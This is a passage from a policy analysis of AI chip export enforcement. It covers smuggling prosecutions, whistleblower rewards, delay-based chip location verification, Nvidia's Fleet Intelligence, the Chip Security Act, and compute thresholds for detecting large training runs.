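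Cadence's violations took place between 2015 and 2020, but it didn't settle until 2025. Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026) reports that BIS wants to extend the time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten. This would keep some old cases from expiring, which is useful against companies that still exist ten years later. It wouldn't speed up any case, and investigators with ten years might take longer.

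Court records offer a few hints about how smugglers respond to being stopped. Hsu carried on after the Atlanta stop, and the men in the Georgia case allegedly tried again after their first order fell through. Ten days after prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper in December 2025, Sun and others were allegedly moving serial-number stickers onto dummy servers, although by then they had an earlier shipment to hide. These cases do not show that deterrence fails in general, because people who were deterred by a case like Hsu's would not appear in court records.

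### Manufacturers and distributors

The same arithmetic suggests that fines deter legitimate sellers much more effectively. A distributor with a 10 percent margin that faces a fine of twice the sale price should refuse a suspicious order if the chance of being fined is above 5 percent. Refusing costs even less when honest customers are waiting for the same servers. A large seller also risks its reputation, its credit line and the confidence of its shareholders. About a week after prosecutors announced charges against Super Micro's co-founder, investors sued the company on 25 March 2026, alleging that it had misled them about its export compliance. Nvidia expanded its compliance programmes in November 2026, according to *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs* (Bangura, 2026). That was just before Huang testified to the Senate, so political pressure may have been a bigger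 reason than fear of a fine.

Large companies don't necessarily take fines seriously. Peters, quoted by Alvarez & Marsal, has complained that such companies too often treat penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer interviewed by Kharon, thought the size of the Applied Materials penalty partly reflected a belief that big companies ignore small penalties.

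A company's interests can also differ from those of the people who run its sales. Super Micro had strong reasons to avoid the alleged scheme, but prosecutors say that a co-founder and a general manager worked around its compliance staff. Executives like these face a real threat of prison, at least if they live in the United States. Employees can also lose their jobs. Alvarez & Marsal say that Applied's settlement required the company to dismiss compliance staff responsible for the shipments.

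The harder problem is that a seller that accepts a plausible false answer may not have known enough to have broken the law. Even a careless seller runs a fairly small risk, because BIS is reportedly cautious. None of the settlements described above involved a company that sold AI chips to a front company. A civil case against a distributor that ignored obvious warnings would probably change more sellers' behaviour than convicting another broker, because other distributors have assets to lose and lawyers who would read the settlement.

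### Paying informants

Tips can raise smugglers' chance of being caught without an inspector in every warehouse. The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay informants for tips. The Senate passed it unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Rounds's *Rounds legislation to prevent smuggling of American semiconductors into China*. A House committee approved its own version 43 to 1 in April, the last House action listed in FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025).

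Under the Senate text, someone whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. Foreigners would qualify, which matters because most diversion happens abroad. Informants could report anonymously, though BIS could require their names before paying. The Commerce Department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible, and would have to open a formal investigation if it was. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

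The model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which pays the same percentages. Grunewald reports that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, which implies that tips contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. In one case, three insiders shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid $415 million. Few studies have examined whether the programme reduces lawbreaking, but they suggest that it has reduced fraud in financial reporting and deterred some insider trading.

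Chip smugglers, unlike many violators in securities fraud cases, often can't pay large fines. This limits whistleblower rewards, which are a share of what the government collects. If BIS had fined Hao Global the maximum of $320 million on $160 million of chips, the reward for the person who reported the pallets in New Jersey would nominally have been at least $32 million. But the government would have collected very little from Hao Global, so the actual reward would have been small. An engineer who reported a solvent server maker for diverting the same chips could have received the full amount.

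The bill therefore offers the most to people inside large companies, which fines already deter to some extent. Compliance staff and internal auditors, who are among the best-placed witnesses, generally couldn't collect an award until 120 days after reporting the problem inside the company, with exceptions if the company was obstructing an investigation or serious financial harm was likely. The delay gives a company a fair chance to correct an honest mistake, but it also gives smugglers enough time to move many servers.

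Congress could fix part of this by paying rewards from seized goods. The Senate bill mentions forfeitures among its aims, but its rules for calculating awards refer only to fines. A 10 percent reward on the $50 million in chips seized in Operation Gatekeeper would have been $5 million, enough to interest a warehouse worker, a freight clerk or one of the 20 to 30 people in the smugglers' group chat. Such rewards would also encourage people to report chips before they leave the country, while they can still be seized.

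BIS would need more investigators to handle more tips. IAPS acknowledges the objection that BIS already struggles to follow its leads, but argues that insiders would provide better ones, with documents and names. This seems right for a tip like the one in New Jersey, which an agent could check in an afternoon. To check a report about false leases in Malaysia, an officer would still have to go there and would need the Malaysian government's permission.

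## Can a chip prove where it is?

An AI chip that is switched on and online can provide good evidence that it is in the right country, without a visit or the host government's help. Engineers call this location verification. For example, it could show whether chips are in Malaysia before an officer asks the government there for permission to inspect the server. A slow reply to a location check is much weaker evidence than a fast one, and a chip in a box provides none.

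### Timing a signed reply

The leading method relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a version that uses features already built into advanced chips. A check has four steps:

1. A trusted computer at a known address, or "landmark server", sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
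2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only this chip holds, and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which identifies the chip. Since the number is new each time, nobody can answer with a recording of an old reply.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The last step is a short formula, where t is the time for the round trip and v is the speed of the signal:

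d = v × t / 2

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply that arrives 1 millisecond after the request means the chip is at most 100 km away. The true distance is normally shorter, because cables bend and the chip takes time to sign its reply.

Suppose a chip is licensed for use in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from it in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then within 200 km of the server. A genuine reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds, so any faster reply rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away.

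A cautious verifier would allow for a faster signal. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests assuming a speed of 200 km per millisecond only where the whole connection is certain to be fibre, and otherwise 300, the speed of light in a vacuum. At the higher speed, a reply after 1 millisecond means the chip could be up to 150 km away, and the cut-off for Hainan falls to about 13 milliseconds. A well-connected data centre in Johor could still reply well within that time.

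### Why a slow reply proves little

If the reply from Johor took 25 milliseconds instead, the chip could be up to 2,500 km away, a range that includes part of southern China. It could also be at the location on the licence, behind a congested network. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because whoever runs the server can add delay but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows.

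Ordinary network delays can be large. In September 2024, the LessWrong post's author, in British Columbia, compared response times from Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon's responded several times faster, and Microsoft's response time implied a distance reaching across the Pacific. The author doubled every distance by multiplying the speed by the full round-trip time instead of half of it, but this error doesn't affect the difference in response times.

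A slow reply can still be a useful warning. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, deliberately slowing the replies produces a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. The warning is more convincing when the verifier can compare the reply with the chip's history. The verifier should follow up if a chip answered in 2 milliseconds for six months and now takes 40, but a chip that has always taken 40 may just need a closer landmark server.

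Using more servers also narrows down the chip's possible location, because each reply defines a circle around one server and the chip has to be inside all of the circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests satellite links for sites near the border of a restricted country, where the circles may be too wide. The owner would probably have to install an antenna, and someone would have to pay for the satellite service.

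A fast reply is also evidence of a chip's location only if the chip's key is secret, because the timing locates whatever device signed the message. If an attacker obtained the key, or took over a landmark server, the records could show a chip in Malaysia while it was somewhere else. Avellar and Grunewald suggest two partial remedies, a register that ties every chip to a site and a dense network of servers near the countries where diversion is most likely. A third would be to identify each chip by small physical quirks that are hard to copy. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) reports a small-scale test of this, which covered the chip's identity but not its location.

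### How accurate is it on real chips?

Researchers have published little about the method's accuracy on real AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald mention a "rudimentary" prototype on Nvidia's H100 but give no error figure. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also describes a successful H100 demonstration. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), Nvidia showed its own software privately in 2025, and an Nvidia official said it would locate a chip about as well as other internet-based services can. These reports are good evidence that a chip can sign a timed reply, but they don't show how often the check would give a wrong or useless answer across thousands of data centres with different networks.

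The most specific accuracy figure, about 20 miles (32 km) at best, comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports the figure from another outlet's account. A signal takes about 0.32 milliseconds to travel 20 miles of fibre and back, so an unexplained delay of that length is enough to cause a 20-mile error.

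An error of 20 miles is small enough for the main purpose of the chip controls. An inspector could tell whether a chip was in Malaysia or China even if the error were thirty times larger. The error matters more when a licence names a building. Parts of Johor are less than 20 miles from central Singapore, so the method might not show which side of the strait a chip was on, let alone which of two neighbouring data centres held it.

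### Inspectors, papers and returned chips

Timing is useful partly because the alternatives are slow or easy to fool. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of several methods that governments could introduce within about a year. The table gives their ratings and adds whether each method can find a chip that is still in its packaging.

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Boxed chips | Main weakness |
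|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | High | Yes, if inspectors open the boxes | Needs staff, time and permission |
| Trace of export papers | Low | Only on paper | People can forge documents |
| Live video tour | Medium | Yes, if staff open the boxes | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Order to return randomly chosen chips | High | Yes | Needs a register and trained staff to receive chips |
| Timed replies | High | No | Works only when the chip is on and online |

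The "high" rating for timed replies looks generous. Huang testified that computers often stay boxed for weeks or months, so timed replies would miss a new shipment for much of the period when smugglers are most likely to move it. To cover some of that time, US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging stops being useful once someone unpacks the server.

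Return orders would let BIS check chips that are still in their boxes without sending an inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to the nearest US embassy or consulate. If a buyer had diverted 5 percent of its chips, an order for 60 of them would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Data centre operators already know how to swap chips. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that operators of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. But flights within Asia take only a few hours, so meeting a two-day deadline is imperfect evidence that a chip was in the country all along. The embassy would also need staff who can recognise a replica.

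Company declarations are cheap and catch careless mistakes, but they are little use against a buyer who is willing to lie. Hsu's false statement to Lenovo was one such declaration. Inventory software improves on declarations only if it gets its information from the chips themselves, because a location that an employee types into a spreadsheet is still a declaration.

Signed replies and visits work best together. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector could quickly check serial numbers first, then request a signed reply from a powered-on chip. Someone could use a hair dryer to move a serial-number sticker onto a dummy server, which would pass the first check but fail the second because it has no key to sign with.

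CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, reaches a similar conclusion. CSET favours timed replies, with physical inspections to investigate leads, and considers this combination more robust than inventory tools, mailed-in chips or video. It warns that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention, and expects the benefit to come from generating leads and raising smugglers' costs.

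### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already offers a tool that could supply some of this evidence. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for companies that manage many chips. The customer installs a small program on each server, which records power use, temperature, workload levels, hardware errors and software versions and sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud service. These readings are mainly useful for finding failing or idle chips.

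The tool also checks each chip's identity and software. According to Nvidia's description of the general release in May 2026, the chip signs a set of measurements with its built-in certificate, daily or on request, producing a statement called an attestation. An Nvidia server then compares the measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass is strong evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but it doesn't show where the chip is.

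It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes location. The Nvidia official quoted by Free Malaysia Today said the software would measure the delay to Nvidia's servers. In its May 2026 description, Nvidia doesn't mention delay, but says customers can view their chips by "compute zones", groups of servers enrolled at the same site. If an auditor's location record came only from that enrolment, it would list genuine chips but rely on the company's declaration of where they were. Such a record would expose dummies, but not necessarily real servers that had moved.

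Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but its attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. Every chip in the Gatekeeper case was an H100 or H200.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and that the tool is free and already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. That is fewer than the 136,000 chips that Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia has not said what share of its chips the tool covers.

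The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, which rents out chips. It might not cover the buyer in the Super Micro case, which allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, and it would not cover Hsu's purchases inside the United States. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for customers that refuse.

Nvidia therefore keeps most of the control. It runs the servers that check the signatures, decides which customers have to take part, and can change the terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, says that BIS audits use the records, but Nvidia hasn't said whether BIS will see anything between audits. A customer who installs the program can presumably remove it. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the verification servers to avoid conflicts of interest.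 This seems right, since a warning about a large customer could cost Nvidia hundreds of millions of dollars in sales.

### From 180 days to a choice of methods

Congress may require location checks by law. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the US House in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a revised text in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised text's main provisions and compares them with the original. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, but the quoted passages are clear enough to show the main changes.

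| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern"; site audits can count |
| Deadline for the rule | 180 days | One year |
| What companies must report | Credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, with the wrong user, or that someone tampered with it | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern, after reasonable time for repairs |
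| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Power to require them | Commerce must, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may |
| Government record of each chip's place and user | Optional | Optional |

Most of the changes weaken the bill. The first version required every exported chip to have some way to verify its location, but the second lets the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random. This matters because people can prepare for an inspection they expect, as allegedly happened before the December 2025 inspection in the Super Micro case. Even if the act became law this month, the basic requirement might not apply until December 2027, and stronger mechanisms might not be required until about December 2030.

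The new reporting duty is stricter in one respect but narrower in another. Under the 2025 text, licensed companies had to report only if they obtained credible information about a violation, so a company that avoided finding out had nothing to report. Under the 2026 text, a failed check is enough to require a report. But the new duty covers only diversion to destinations of concern. A chip that moved from its licensed address in Kuala Lumpur to an unlicensed buyer in Jakarta would have triggered a report under the old text but might not under the new one.

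The act is now one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the annual defence bill. Faisal describes the version under negotiation as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If inventory monitoring alone is enough, Nvidia's customers might comply with something close to the present Fleet Intelligence, and BIS would get no independent measurement of location. Senator Warren seems to expect more, since according to Faisal she wants every exported chip to carry a tag that shows which country it ends up in.

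### Is tracking feasible, and at what price?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him otherwise in private. Nvidia's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review.

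Foster has an interest in the bill, Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Still, the account fits Nvidia's public demonstration of delay-based location software, which the company can hardly regard as impossible. The association could be right that the technology is "untested", at least at the scale of a legal requirement, and its other members may be further behind than Nvidia.

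Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that tracking isn't feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in opaque, many-layered systems, and that a location means little if you don't know who is using the chip. The first claim is less convincing, since a chip can sign a reply no matter who owns the building it is in. The second is correct, because a chip in Singapore has the same location whether its user is an American bank or a company in Shenzhen.

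Running the checks would cost little compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware work at under $1 million and a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, the upper figure is $12.50 per chip per year, while a chip costs perhaps $25,000. Neither estimate covers visits to sites where the check fails. CSET is more guarded and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Customers have costs too. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there already face "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the new licence rules. He added that his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

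### Backdoors and lost customers

Nvidia's main security argument is against kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. A location check only needs the chip to sign a number. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigned for the bill, replied that a software update would be enough for location checks and couldn't read customers' data. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software also suggests that location tracking doesn't require a kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that Nvidia couldn't use the software to switch off a chip, even after finding the chip in China.

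The worry about kill switches has some basis, however. The original bill also ordered a study of ways to change how chips work after someone has illegally acquired them, and required it to consider new vulnerabilities, which suggests that the drafters saw the risk. Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect. A fault in that system could stop a lawful data centre from working, whereas a fault in a location check produces a false alarm. Supporters could defend location checks more easily if the law kept them separate from controls that can disable a chip.

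Any extra software adds some risk, even if it only reports. A list of every advanced chip's location and owner would be worth stealing. Under the earlier text, as the Center for AI Safety said, companies would run the checks and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. The March 2026 version requires a report when a check merely fails, so BIS would also learn about many lawful sites.

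Foreign customers might also buy elsewhere if they think Washington is watching them. China's government accused Nvidia of putting backdoors in its chips in August 2025 (Schneier on Security, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025), and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asks in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* whether embedded controls would preserve trust in American technology. The bill's sponsors respond that reliable checks would let Washington approve larger shipments with less delay. This could be a good trade for a buyer in Malaysia, because the five-country licence rule has already made waiting expensive. Sales to China are a weaker reason for concern, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue there. The larger risk is probably in countries that want to buy freely from both the United States and China,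 but nobody has published a good estimate of how many sales would be lost because of tracking.

### What happens when a chip goes silent?

A chip can stop responding because it has broken, its owner has switched it off or moved it to a new building, a firewall has changed, or it is being smuggled. The first four are common. If operators worldwide replaced chips at the rate in the supercomputing study, about 4,500 of every million tracked chips would permanently stop responding each year, or twelve a day, even with no smuggling. Power cuts and network faults would also cause many temporary outages.

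BIS has too few officers abroad to investigate each of these, but it wouldn't need to. Random failures usually affect one chip at a time, while smuggled servers tend to leave in batches. A single chip that stopped responding could wait for the next audit, but if two hundred servers stopped on the same night while other machines in the building kept responding, that would justify a call the next morning.

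Someone has to receive the alert and know where the chip should be. If a server is resold three times, the original exporter may not know. CSET therefore proposes that one body track each chip's intended location for its whole life and report when the chip is elsewhere. The body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. This would also stop each owner from claiming that another owner was responsible for reporting.

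A chip that has never answered is a harder case. Smugglers who take servers straight from the airport to China need not connect them to any landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors who concentrated on declared facilities missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. A location system has the same weakness if it covers only the chips that owners choose to enrol. BIS could enrol chips from the manufacturers' sales lists, as with the proposed register, and also set a deadline, for instance 90 days after delivery, by which each chip has to answer or its owner has to show it in its box. The 2,107 servers that Super Micro's staff counted in August 2025 would, if real, have contained about 16,900 chips, at eight per server. If the prosecutors are right that the servers were dummies, none of those chips could have answered from that building.

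The follow-up could then become stricter in stages. The system's operator would first ask the owner for an explanation. If it was poor, the operator would ask for a live video tour in which staff held up a code and opened servers the auditor chose. The next step could be an order to return a few chips, and the last a visit. BIS officers would need the host government's consent to visit, but a sales contract could give Nvidia's staff or an independent auditor the right to enter. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS create one, because otherwise it would need many more staff to expand inspections.

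By the time anyone visited, any chips that had been smuggled out would probably be in China, and a location record would not bring them back. The alert would be most useful for stopping the next sale. If the front company's first few hundred servers had failed to respond, Super Micro could have refused to deliver the rest until they did.

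## Could an agency detect an unlawful training run?

A location check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. To detect an unlawful training run, an agency has to learn who is using the chips and for how much computing. It could probably find the building housing a very large run without anyone's help, but it could not tell from outside what the chips were doing. A run a tenth of that size fits inside an ordinary data centre, and the agency would depend on the developer, the landlord or an employee to report it.

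### Which runs break a rule

Laws on AI training measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The European Union, California and New York each set a compute threshold, a total amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. None of them forbids a developer to start a larger run, but the developer breaks the law by failing to report or publish what it requires. The US control on remote access (the use of distant chips over a network) instead limits how much chip capacity Chinese companies can rent abroad without a licence.

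| Rule | Trigger | Authority | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access control | Chips with a combined TPP above 12 million, serving companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | BIS | Twice the transaction's value; 20 years in prison for wilful violations | 19 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
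| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Office has the broadest powers over developers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a training run passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Companies plan runs of this size months ahead, so the notice should normally arrive before training ends. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents and test a model through its programming interface or source code. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or fine its developer. Independent scientists on an advisory panel can alert the office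 if they think a model has crossed the threshold without the required notice.

The Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them work on research funding, industrial policy or rules for other AI products, so only some are available to look for developers that failed to notify the Commission. The Office's powers also cover only models on the European market, so a Chinese developer that trains a model in Malaysia and uses it only in China does not have to notify the Commission.

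California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But nobody has to register a run before it starts, and the law created no inspectorate. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) examines how California is implementing the law and expects its choices to affect AI governance well beyond the state.

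New York's law has the same threshold and sets up a dedicated office, but developers have no duties under it until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes all three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A US federal executive order of October 2023 created a reporting duty that was more useful for detection. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the locations of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

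### The 12 million limit on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy H100s could often rent them lawfully. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein describes this in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and says the new rule narrows the old position without entirely reversing it.

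The rule does this by attaching the licence requirement to the chips. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Compute is significant if the chips' combined TPP is above 12 million. Dividing by the TPP of one H100 gives:

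12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is 95 eight-chip servers, which together draw about a megawatt. With the newer B200, a customer reaches the limit at about 330 chips.

An operator can't avoid the limit just by splitting a customer's chips between two of its buildings. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. This would also help inspectors, who could then count the chips in one part of the building.

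The "knowledge" test is harder to check. It applies at the time of the transaction, so an exporter who ships chips to a Malaysian cloud company in March has not broken the rule if the company unexpectedly signs a large Chinese customer in June. The duty to get a licence then falls on the data centre's owner or operator, or on whoever else makes the transfer. This is sensible, because the operator can see the customer and the exporter often can't. But the operator is a foreign company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may struggle to visit, and BIS would have to show that the operator knew who its customer's ultimate parent was. BIS requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect Chinese ownership, which makes it harder for an operator to claim that it never asked about ownership.

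Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue to provide it without one "face future export restrictions". Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the 90 days as time for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales, but according to the rule's explanation, the period is for data centres with existing services.

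The deadline could give BIS its first list of overseas data centres that admit to serving large Chinese customers. BIS could compare the list with sales records and ask any data centres missing from it for an explanation. But some operators may hesitate to apply, because an application might look like an admission that they had broken the law. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful.

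BIS will decide applications case by case, so an officer who finds a Chinese company training a model in Johor still has to check whether the data centre has a licence. There is also an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems can run on the same chips as large language models. Even if an operator truthfully reported renting 2,000 chips to a Chinese retailer, BIS would need evidence of what the chips were running to know whether the exemption applied.

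The control appears not to cover chips inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release that the control targets remote computing through data centres in third countries, and a chip that stays in Virginia has not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would cover more by treating remote access much like a shipment. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal.

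### How large is a training run?

The size of a run depends on how quickly the developer wants to finish. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or about 40 percent of the H100's advertised 16-bit speed, is a reasonable assumption. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 H100s

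Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and the server's other parts. The whole run therefore draws about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 average American homes.

| Training compute | H100s and power, 90 days | H100s and power, 360 days | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 760; 1.1 MW | 190; 0.3 MW | Most that a customer at the US remote-access limit could do in 90 days |
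| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200; 4.5 MW | 800; 1.1 MW | EU threshold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000; 45 MW | 8,000; 11 MW | California and New York thresholds |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000; 450 MW | 80,000; 110 MW | Ten times the state thresholds |

The American limit is strict compared with the thresholds. A company with 760 H100s would need more than a year to reach the EU's threshold and about ten years to reach California's. But the limit applies to capacity at one time, while the thresholds apply to total computation. A company that rented 1,000 H100s for a week would exceed the limit while doing only about 2 × 10²³ FLOP of work, whereas one that ran 700 all year would stay under it and could do almost 10²⁵ FLOP.

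Newer chips are faster, so a training run of a given size needs fewer of them. About 14,000 B200s, for example, could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Training with faster 8-bit arithmetic can nearly halve that number, because the laws count operations regardless of precision.

A training run that draws 45 megawatts is hard to hide, though buildings that draw that much power are no longer unusual. Megaspeed alone imported enough chips for four such runs at once. A 4.5-megawatt run could fit in one hall of a commercial data centre shared with other customers.

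### Runs have been smaller than outsiders thought

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes the further detail that many models used "considerably less" and relays a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and follow instructions.

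Outsiders usually estimate a model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it learned from:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The active parameters are the weights that the model uses for each piece of text, and tokens are the pieces. Developers of closed models publish neither number, so estimators infer them from prices, speeds and likely profit margins. Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on LessWrong, revised one in reply to backslashN. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of training text for each. He now thinks 450 billion and 60 are more likely. Putting both guesses into the formula gives:

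Old guess: 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶

New guess: 6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵

Two plausible changes in assumptions cut the estimate by three-quarters, from well above California's threshold to below it. An agency that had opened a case based on the first estimate would have been wrong about whether the law covered the models. Agencies can use estimates like these to decide which developers to question, but the estimates are too uncertain to prove a violation near a threshold.

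Kaplan's statement also weakens the case for a threshold as high as 10²⁶, because some of the most capable models of 2026 may not count as frontier models under California's law. Anthropic would still owe the state a safety framework if it had trained one model above the threshold, but a competitor that stayed just below it could release an equally capable model without any of these duties. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers most of the models Kaplan described, though he gave only an upper limit. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

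The commenter backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than the designers of such agreements had assumed. Nesov replied more cautiously that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guessed that Fable 5.0, a stronger Anthropic model, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that methods discovered since then could reproduce it with 10²⁶.

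Another improvement of the same size would reduce the run to about 11,000 H100s for 90 days. One more would reduce it to 3,600 H100s and about 5 megawatts. A fixed threshold would gradually stop covering models of a given ability, and lowering it to keep covering them would require the agency to find ever smaller runs. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, so an agency would already face this problem.

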